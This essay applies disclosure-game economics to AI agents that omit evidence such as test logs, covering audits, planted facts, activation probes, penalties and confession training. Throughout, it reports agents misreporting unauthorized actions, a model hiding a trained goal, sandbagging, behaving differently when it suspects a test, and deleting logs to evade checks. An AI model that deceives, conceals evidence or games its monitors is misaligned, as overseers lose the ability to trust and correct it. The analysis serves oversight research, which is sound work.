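False alarms also hurt some agents that have no log. With d = 0.5 and a = 10 percent, the overseer rates every flagged agent at 0.21, including those without logs, whose software has an average quality of 0.5. Nine in ten agents without logs are not flagged, and she rates them at 0.38, compared with 0.33 if there were no detector. If she treated each flag as proof, she would rate the other tenth even lower than 0.21.

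### A pass mark drawn at random

An overseer who can't search for the log may be able to examine the software briefly. Lichtig and Mass (2024), in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, add such a test to Dye's model. The test can return only a limited number of grades, and the receiver announces its design before the sender decides whether to disclose. She wants the test to tell her about senders that stay silent, but also to lead more senders to disclose.

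Suppose a test has two grades, pass and fail, and p is again 0.25. If the overseer chose the test after the agent had decided whether to attach its log, she would care only about information. Her best test would then have a fixed pass mark of 1/3. She would rate software without a log at 5/9 if it passed and 1/9 if it failed. An agent with a log could predict its own grade, so agents with qualities between 1/3 and 5/9 would withhold their logs and be rated 5/9. Agents with qualities below 1/9 would also withhold theirs.

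She can do better by committing in advance to draw the pass mark at random. Suppose an agent whose log proves 0.4 now passes only 65 percent of the time. If the two ratings stay the same, its average rating from staying silent is 0.65 × 5/9 + 0.35 × 1/9 = 0.4. The agent gains nothing by withholding the log, and Lichtig and Mass assume that an indifferent sender discloses.

The ratings would change with the test, but Lichtig and Mass prove that the best test with two grades still has this form: poor software always fails, good software always passes, and in between, the chance of passing rises with quality and is just low enough to make the agent disclose. The overseer gets more disclosure, but the test sorts silent agents less accurately. Lichtig and Mass see similar uncertainty in bank stress tests, for which the Federal Reserve uses confidential models.

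An overseer of AI agents could try something similar by telling them that she will draw a few checks at random from a large pool. This would help only with agents whose reporting responds to ratings.

### What went into the model

The easiest way to find out what information an AI agent has is to check a copy of the text that the model received. The software that runs the agent assembles this text at every step and can store it. A complete copy shows whether the log was in the input.

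An overseer who takes this to mean that the agent could have reported the log will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 agents have a log in their input, but only 50 can retrieve what it shows. If those 50 are all among the 90, using the input record to detect reportable evidence misses none of them but also flags 40 of the 50 agents that cannot retrieve the log, a false alarm rate of 80 percent. The threshold falls only from 0.41, without any record, to 0.40.

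*The Agent Knew* (2026) studies agents that take unauthorized actions and shows that their reports can contradict their input. The agents often ask for permission afterwards, as if the action were still pending. When the user refuses, they report that they could not complete the action, although it has already succeeded. Their input contained the information needed for a truthful report, and the false reports persisted when researchers inserted the true activity log.

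Missing input therefore can't explain these reports. The overseer can't tell from the copy of the input whether an agent overlooked an entry or misreported it, because the copy would be the same in both cases. The copy also gives her the log's contents, and Ebert and Schneider expect less voluntary disclosure in that situation. That matters little if she always reads the copy, but agents' input can run to hundreds of pages and she may check only a sample.

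### Planting evidence

The overseer can estimate how often an agent reports the evidence it has by planting facts where the agent should come across them and counting how many it reports. Suppose she plants 60 harmless facts that the agent ought to mention, such as a deprecated library or a skipped test, and it reports 54. The estimated reporting rate would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 80 to 95 percent.

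The interval is wide for her purposes. If all agents have logs, half are strategic and the others omit logs at the rate the audit measured, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.29. She would need about 380 facts to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points. Even if the agent had reported all 60, she could not rule out an omission rate of 5 percent, which would put the threshold at 0.18. The calculation also treats the 60 facts as independent, but if she planted twenty in each of three runs, one bad run could account for most of the omissions.

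Someone also has to decide what counts as a report. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) has a procedure for this in customer service. Annotators record whether each of the agent's replies contains any of five kinds of information, including corrections of the user's false assumptions and facts that the agent retrieved on its own initiative. They see the agent's instructions and its conversation with the user but not its reasoning or tool use, so a fact that appears only in the reasoning doesn't count as reported. They also mark when the user makes a decision, which an overseer could use to check whether a fact was reported in time to affect that decision.

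Automatic counting needs a control group. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) planted instructions in the prompts of eight models and used fixed text patterns to search their chains of thought for signs of them. When two blinded rounds of labeling checked 120 of these texts, the patterns for direct references to an instruction were right only 63.9 percent of the time, so the study bases no result on those patterns alone. The researchers also ran the same tasks with nothing planted, 1,520 times in all, to measure how often their methods found an instruction that wasn't there. In the invented audit, if the grader wrongly credits the agent with reporting a fact in 20 percent of the cases where it reported none, the true reporting rate is about 88 percent instead of 90.

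The larger doubt is whether planted facts resemble the evidence that matters. An overseer can plant only what she can think of and put into words. A sign of a fault that the agent picked up across many files is harder to retrieve and state, so the agent's rate for planted facts may be well above its rate for such signs. Where she puts the facts also matters. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) places its plants where a company's staff would write, in Slack messages, comments on support tickets and shared documents. Those plants are lures meant to make an agent report falsehoods or ignore its instructions, so the results don't measure omission. But an audit could use the same placement method, along with the benchmark's "safe twins", which are control tasks that a model fails if it refuses to act.

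A model may also recognize a planted fact as a test. OpenAI's o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned an evaluation, and a planted fact could prompt the same caution. If the agent recognized half of the 60 facts as planted and reported all of those, it reported only 24 of the other 30, or 80 percent. Auditors can check for this by using the real failures that the test system records. If the agent reports these less often than planted failures of the same kind, the audit overstates how often the agent reports what it knows.

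Asking directly would also fail with some models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, describes one in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). Its researchers trained the model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having a hidden goal. The model kept denying it under repeated questioning and admitted it only when given a password. FAR.AI built the model to demonstrate such concealment, so the example shows that it is possible but not that it is common. FAR.AI concludes that overseers need to read models' internal states.

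### Reading activations

An overseer could use a probe to learn that an agent has information it is not reporting, whether or not decodable information counts as known. Most recent work trains probes to detect lies or deception rather than the missing fact. Such a probe should detect strategic withholding but might well miss an accidental omission, such as an agent leaving out its log.

*AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes to recognize falsification, concealment and equivocation by agents that use tools. The probes had excellent AUROC, a common measure of accuracy that gives the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. But the share of deceptive cases they caught while keeping false alarms rare was much lower.

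| Target | AUROC | Caught at 2% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 56.8% | 18.9% |
| Any of the three | 0.943 | 35.9% | – |

If the overseer had only one report to check, the figures in the second row would lower the threshold in the test-log example from 0.33 to 0.30. False alarms accumulate over long jobs because the false alarm rate applies to each turn. At 2 percent per turn, with independent errors, 64 percent of honest agents would trigger at least one alarm over 50 turns. Most of the deceptive cases were falsifications, so the results are weaker evidence about concealment, which is closer to the case of a missing log.

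These numbers are also hard to interpret because the agents ran on Gemini, while the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model that processed the record of what the agents had done. The probes could therefore detect only what another model could work out from that record. This may be useful to an overseer, but it doesn't give access to what Gemini knew and didn't write down.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes of the agents' own activations with a separate monitor model and with asking the agents about their own behavior. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than either alternative did. The methods were closer by AUROC, and the probes led for only two of the three largest models. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

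In another test, the researchers recorded a model's answers to exam questions and then pressured it to change them. Probes of the model's activations could detect whether the new answer matched the original belief. But for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, asking the model and reading its output probabilities was about as accurate, and both methods scored near the maximum. Where that holds, probing adds little to asking, at least when the model has no stake in its answer to the follow-up question.

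A probe can also learn something other than what its designers intended. Developers often train probes on examples in which the model is supposed to tell the truth. In these examples the true answer is also the prescribed answer, so nothing in the training data determines which of the two the probe tracks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will be wrong when that answer is false. If an agent is instructed to say that a failed login test passed, for example, the probe will indicate a pass. On such yes-or-no questions it will do worse than guessing, and an overseer might wrongly conclude that the model no longer encodes the truth.

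*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested probes under more realistic conditions by having auditors identify which models were deliberately underperforming. One model, Cedar, had high deception scores across many evaluations, and they were higher when it was underperforming than when the auditors' opponents restored its abilities with a password. The scores did not rise for Oak, another underperforming model. The probes also reacted to unrelated behaviors, and although the auditors could see that this caused false alarms, they had no reliable way to correct for it.

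Training a second model to describe activations in plain language would not remove these problems. A fluent description can be wrong, and researchers would have to compare descriptions with facts planted in advance to measure how often this happens. The measured error rate may not apply to real evidence, because planted facts may not resemble it.

### Inferring possession from patterns of silence

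Economists usually cannot inspect a manager's files, so they estimate how often managers have information from what they disclose. *Estimating Disclosure Models* (Marinovic 2020) explains the simplest method. In Dye's model with normally distributed values, each p implies a particular frequency of silence, so p can be calculated from the observed frequency. In the uniform test-log example, the frequency of silence is √p. If 46 percent of agents are silent, then p is 0.46², or about 0.21.

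In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) apply a richer model to annual earnings forecasts. They estimate that managers face some obstacle to disclosure 35 percent of the time and withhold information 17 percent of the time when they have it. Out of 1,000 opportunities to disclose, managers would face an obstacle in 350 and strategically withhold information in about 110. They would therefore be silent in about 460 cases, and have information in 24 percent of those. The estimates also imply that managers withhold a third less than they would if investors did not become more skeptical of silence.

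These figures depend heavily on the model. The table shows what different models infer when senders are silent about 46 percent of the time.

| Model | Senders without evidence or unable to disclose | Silences that are strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Dye's, uniform values | 21% | 54% |
| Dye's, normal values | 24% | 47% |
| Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic | 35% | 24% |

Bertomeu, Lian and Marinovic (2022) explain that a given frequency of silence could mean that many managers have no information and few hide it, or that few lack information and many hide it. Without assumptions about the distribution of values, one can only put bounds on how often managers are informed. They must be informed at least as often as they disclose, but when disclosure is free, the upper bound may be 100%. If half of all agents attach a log, then between half and all of them have one. For all of them to have one, every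 withheld log would have to lie just below the threshold, and one cannot exclude that from the data alone.

The 2020 model narrows the range by further assuming that forecasts and earnings are normally distributed, and that managers care about the current share price and have other motives that vary at random. It also assumes that whether a manager is informed tends to persist from one year to the next, so a long run of silences suggests that he has nothing to disclose. The actual earnings become public later, which provides a check on what a silent manager might have known. A manager who had a forecast but could not publish it for some unrelated reason would look the same as one who had no forecast, so an "obstacle" need not be a lack of information.

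Estimates of how often firms conceal information depend on the model's assumptions. *The dynamics of concealment* (Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues, 2022) models managers who build reputations over time. It estimates that managers have superior information about half of the time and that firms conceal information about 40 percent of the time. Even if the 40 percent counts only periods in which managers had something to conceal, it is more than twice the earlier estimate of 17 percent.

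An overseer with records of thousands of runs could try the same approach on AI agents. Unlike investors, she can rerun the tests on a sample of silent agents and learn what their logs would have shown. But the method at least partly assumes premise 5, and this can make its conclusions badly wrong. The earlier population, which tended to omit bad logs without any strategy, has the same rate of silence and the same average quality among silent agents as Dye's model with p = 0.25. An overseer who fitted that model would conclude that a quarter of the agents had no log and that half of the silent ones were hiding one, when every agent had a log and none was hiding it. She could catch the mistake by checking whether any of the logs she received fell below the threshold.

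## Rewarding disclosure and penalising silence

An overseer who catches an agent withholding a log can penalise the agent as well as correct its rating. Suppose she fines it 0.5, in the same units as the rating, and finds one in five withheld logs. An agent that withholds its log then expects to lose 0.1. To separate the effect of the fine from the effect of detection, assume that she checks only after the ratings are final.

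An agent at the threshold is now indifferent between a rating of T and the silence value minus the expected fine, f. With p = 0.25, substituting this into Dye's formula for the silence value gives

3T² + (2 + 6f)T = 1 − 2f.

| Expected fine f | Threshold T | Silence value | Silences that are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 33% |
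| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

An expected fine of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.24. The silence value rises only from 0.33 to 0.34, even though fewer agents now withhold bad logs. The rise is small because, by the minimum principle, Dye's threshold gives the lowest possible silence value, and small changes in the threshold near that minimum have little effect on the value. Larger fines raise the silence value more, which makes withholding more tempting, so the expected fine has to reach 0.5 before every agent with a log attaches it.

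Agents without logs benefit from these fines as long as the overseer never fines one of them by mistake. If she can't tell who has a log and deducts 0.1 from every silent agent, the threshold is again 0.24, but 58 percent of the deductions fall on agents without logs. If she deducts 0.5, all of the deductions fall on agents without logs.

### Damages for the buyer

A penalty can also lead to less disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, modeled a seller who has a legal duty to disclose what he knows about an asset. If an auditor or reporter discovers after the sale that the seller withheld an estimate of the asset's value, he pays the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment, the difference between the price and what buyers would have paid if he had disclosed the estimate. Dye found that heavier damages make the seller disclose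 less often.

The damages don't change how the seller compares his options. If he expects to pay back half of any overpayment, he still keeps the other half, so he withholds whenever silence brings the higher price. But buyers pay more for a silent seller's asset because it comes with a chance of damages, so more sellers withhold.

Dye used a normal distribution. With the uniform distribution from the test-log example and p = 0.25, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.39 if expected damages are half the overpayment, and to 0.47 if they are nine tenths. Damages do have one benefit in his model, as they encourage a seller who can improve the asset before the sale to invest more in it. A better asset is less likely to leave him with bad news to hide.

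The overseer of an AI agent receives no damages, so the second step does not apply to her, but the first does. If she fines agents in proportion to how much she overrated them, any expected fine smaller than the overrating leaves the threshold at 0.33. If the expected fine is larger than the overrating, every agent with a log attaches it. A fixed fine works more gradually, deterring the agents just below the threshold, which had little to gain from withholding.

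Penalties for hiding bad news can also discourage the disclosure of good news. In *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), a firm must pay to disclose good news but can disclose bad news for free, and it risks a lawsuit if it conceals bad news that later comes out. The more investors expect this risk to bring out bad news, the more favorably they interpret silence. A firm whose shares are only moderately undervalued then stays silent to save the cost of disclosure. Similarly, if attaching a log lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1, an agent whose log proves 0.55 gets 0.45 by disclosing it. It would disclose if silence were worth 0.33, but not if silence were worth 0.5.

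Marinovic and Varas also consider a whistle-blower who decides whether an investigation is worth its cost. Some concealment then remains however large the penalty, because if no firm concealed anything, nobody would investigate and concealment would become safe. An overseer who checks only when she expects to find something has the same problem. She can avoid it by committing to random checks at a fixed rate.

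### Promising a response in advance

Committing to her ratings in advance would not help her, as the receiver of evidence, under the conditions of the theorem that Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) proved in *Evidence Games* and that Lichtig and Weksler used. In many other strategic situations, a party does better if it can commit before the other side moves.

The test-log example shows this for the rating of silence. Suppose the overseer promises to rate every silent agent at S, and agents with logs below S withhold them. Her average squared error is

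p[1/12 + (1/2 − S)²] + (1 − p)S³/3.

The first term is her error on agents without logs, and the second is her error on agents that withhold their logs. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(1 − 2S) = (1 − p)S², the equation for Dye's threshold. With p = 0.25, her error is 0.037 if she rates silence at the equilibrium value of 1/3, 0.052 if she promises to rate it at 1/2, and 0.083 if she promises to rate it at 0.

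She could instead promise to reward agents for disclosing bad logs. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) explain in the working-paper version why this doesn't help, with the example of a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without a promise, professors with bad evidence hide it, and the dean pays every silent professor 50. To get the bad evidence, he would have to pay those who show it at least as much as those who show nothing. But they are worth less, so if he paid them more, at least one group's salary would be further from its worth than 50 is. The best he can do is pay both groups 50, as before.

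The theorem requires every sender to want a higher rating, whatever its evidence shows. Every sender must be able to reveal all its evidence or make any report that a sender with only part of that evidence could make. The equilibrium must be truth-leaning, as in Jiang's model, with senders having only a slight preference for telling the whole truth. The receiver's payoff must have a single peak and vary smoothly with the rating. Hart and colleagues show by example that the result can fail if any one of these conditions is dropped.

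Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI models. A model with latent knowledge can't reveal all of it, and neither can an agent that may attach only three of its fifty test results. A model that underperforms on purpose may want a middling rating, because a high one would bring harder tasks or closer attention. Hart and colleagues give a similar example with two equally common types of professor. The first has no evidence and a value of 60. The second has bad evidence and a value of 30, and wants a salary as close to 50 as possible. Without a promise, the dean pays both 45. If he promises 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, the second professor has no reason to hide his evidence, since both salaries are equally far from 50. The dean's error falls from 15 for each professor to 10 for the first and zero for the second.

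Commitment also becomes useful when people strongly prefer to tell the truth. Elif Osun and Erkut Ozbay tested the theorem in an experiment and found that commitment changed the outcome. According to *Evidence Games*, a summary by the economic consulting firm Bates White, an aversion to lying can explain this result. Some people show bad evidence even when it lowers their reward, and a receiver who can commit in advance can use this to judge them more accurately.

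Suppose training has given an agent an aversion to withholding that is equivalent to losing 0.1 from its rating. If the overseer promises nothing, the outcome is the same as for a fine of 0.1 in the table. But she could promise to rate silence at 0.38 and any attached log at no less than 0.28. Every agent with a log would then attach it, and the overseer's average squared error would fall from 0.037 to 0.030. To keep the promise, she would have to rate some software at 0.28 after seeing proof that it was worse.

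A more basic limit of the theorem is that the receiver's only decision is the rating, whereas an overseer can also use a log to repair the software. Under the theorem's conditions, promising a good rating for a bad log does not make her ratings more accurate, but the promise may still be worth making if she needs to know about the failed login test.

### Penalties in training

The calculations so far assume that the agent anticipates the penalty and decides accordingly. Developers can also apply a penalty in training by lowering the score of reports that omit a log the model had. This changes how the model tends to report, whether or not it anticipates the penalty.

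In the earlier model of training with β = 10, where raters scored silence at 1/2, the trained model attached a log proving 0.4 in 27 percent of runs. If the developers also deduct 0.1 whenever it withholds a log, the share rises to 50 percent. If they then stop checking, a strategic agent would return to its old threshold, but the trained model would still attach that log half the time.

Training can also teach a model to avoid detection even if the model has no foresight. Suppose that before training, when the model withholds a log, it leaves the log in its working folder 99 times out of 100 and deletes it once. The developers find every log left in the folder and deduct 0.5 for each, but they never notice a deleted one. After training with β = 10, the model withholds logs less often, but it deletes 60 percent of those it withholds.

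Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish their problem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to get people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works only because the auctioneer hands over the object. But developers who train a model want it to answer honestly later, when there may be nobody to reward or punish the answer.

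### Confessions

One approach is to reward disclosure separately from the work. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up to their paper on the method, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI discuss training a model to produce a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession is "rewarded solely for honesty" (quoted in Willison, 2026), so a model that behaved badly in the main task can admit it, collect the reward for honesty and keep the reward it got for the task. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

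In the test log example, the overseer would first settle the rating and then ask what the report left out. An agent that withheld a log proving 0.2 keeps its rating of 0.33 and earns an extra reward for confessing honestly. Silence in the confession can't protect a rating that is already settled, so the agent no longer has a strategic reason to withhold the log there. Asking may also reveal logs that agents omitted by accident.

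The incentive to confess depends on keeping confessions separate from the rest of the model's training. If developers use confessions to decide which behavior to train away, a model that cared about its future training would again have something to lose by confessing. A model also can't confess what it can't put into words. Barak and colleagues hypothesize that this training will make confessions as honest as possible. They also argue that a model is less likely to find ways to game the reward for honesty than the reward for the task. But someone still has to judge whether a confession is honest, which is difficult when only the model has the evidence.

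### The limits of perfect feedback

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and learns to answer questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about temperature against the measurements. Nobody measured sunshine, so developers can score answers about it only against their own beliefs, even though the AI may be able to infer how sunny it was.

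Suppose the developers judge sunshine by the temperature, and this happens to give the right answer on every training day. An agent that reports its own best guess about the sunshine could then earn a perfect score, and so could an agent that predicts what the developers will think.

| Day | Sunshine | Developers' judgment | Honest agent | Agent that predicts the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
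| Training: warm and dry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: cold and wet | no | no | no | no |
| Later: cold and dry | yes | no | yes | no |

Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. They consider training in which the evaluator makes no mistakes but would make some in other circumstances, and prove that it may produce the simulator if the training method has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training. This is because both agents give the same answers in training and so receive the same feedback, however accurate it is. In another of their examples, an engineer correctly labels code as sound or faulty, but the agent later has to judge code whose faults the engineer would miss. An agent that reports on its own software could similarly learn to mention only the faults its overseer would have found.

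If an agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes during training, it can score higher by repeating them than by answering honestly. Suppose she is wrong about 10 percent of answers. If her mistakes are random, an agent can do no better than answer honestly and score 90 percent. If she is always wrong about the same kind of fault, an agent that has learned this scores 100 percent by repeating her mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that in the second case, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances becomes a simulator.

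Training may well produce an honest agent despite the theorem for perfect feedback, which gives no estimate of how often training will fail to do so. The theorem does not apply if the evaluator would judge correctly in every possible situation, or if the training method favors honest agents for some reason other than their scores. For example, developers might train with a probe that checks answers against the model's activations, although the probe would need to be reliable. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods of this kind for future work. They also prove that the honest answer and the true one coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, so rewarding the truth does encourage honesty wherever the evaluator can check the answer.

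### Credit for "I don't know"

In Dye's model, a sender without evidence stays silent because it has no alternative, but a language model can always produce an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such inventions to both stages of training. By learning to predict text, a model learns what a birthday looks like, but it has no way to work out one it has hardly seen. They estimate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers want high scores on standard tests, which mostly reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests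 that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, a preference that RLHF can pass on to models.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

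| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it is wrong nearly three times as often as the other model. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

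Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence level t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer would earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0. A model would then score best by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average, while one with an 80 percent chance would gain 0.2. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt this rule, since a separate test for hallucination would do little while the main rankings still reward guessing.

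Later evidence suggests that models still seldom indicate when they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers were wrong about 44 percent of the time overall, 64 percent when hedged and 40 percent when unhedged, so readers could learn very little from the absence of a hedge. Some questions left out information needed to identify their subject. The model stated its assumption or pointed out the gap before answering in only 27 of 471 attempts at these questions.

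### Invented claims

A grader who gives no credit for "I don't know" penalizes silence, as does an overseer who demands that agents always report something. The damage is limited when the overseer asks for a test log, because by assumption an agent can't fake one. But if she asks whether agents noticed any sign of a fault that the tests don't cover, an agent that noticed nothing can still describe a plausible fault, and she may have no way to check.

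Suppose a model notices a real fault in 20 of 100 runs and reports it in 10. The overseer then starts deducting points from every report that mentions no fault, and the developers train the model on her scores. The model now reports all 20 real faults, but it also invents a fault in half of the other 80 runs. The overseer therefore receives 60 fault reports instead of 10, and only a third of them are true, whereas all of the original 10 were.

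A penalty for false claims deters invention only to the extent that she can expose them. If an invented fault has no other effect on the rating, inventing one gives a better expected rating than silence whenever the deduction for silence is greater than the penalty for a false claim multiplied by the chance of exposure. With a deduction of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.5, she has to expose at least one invention in five to remove this advantage. If she can't expose any, every deduction for silence gives invention the better expected rating.
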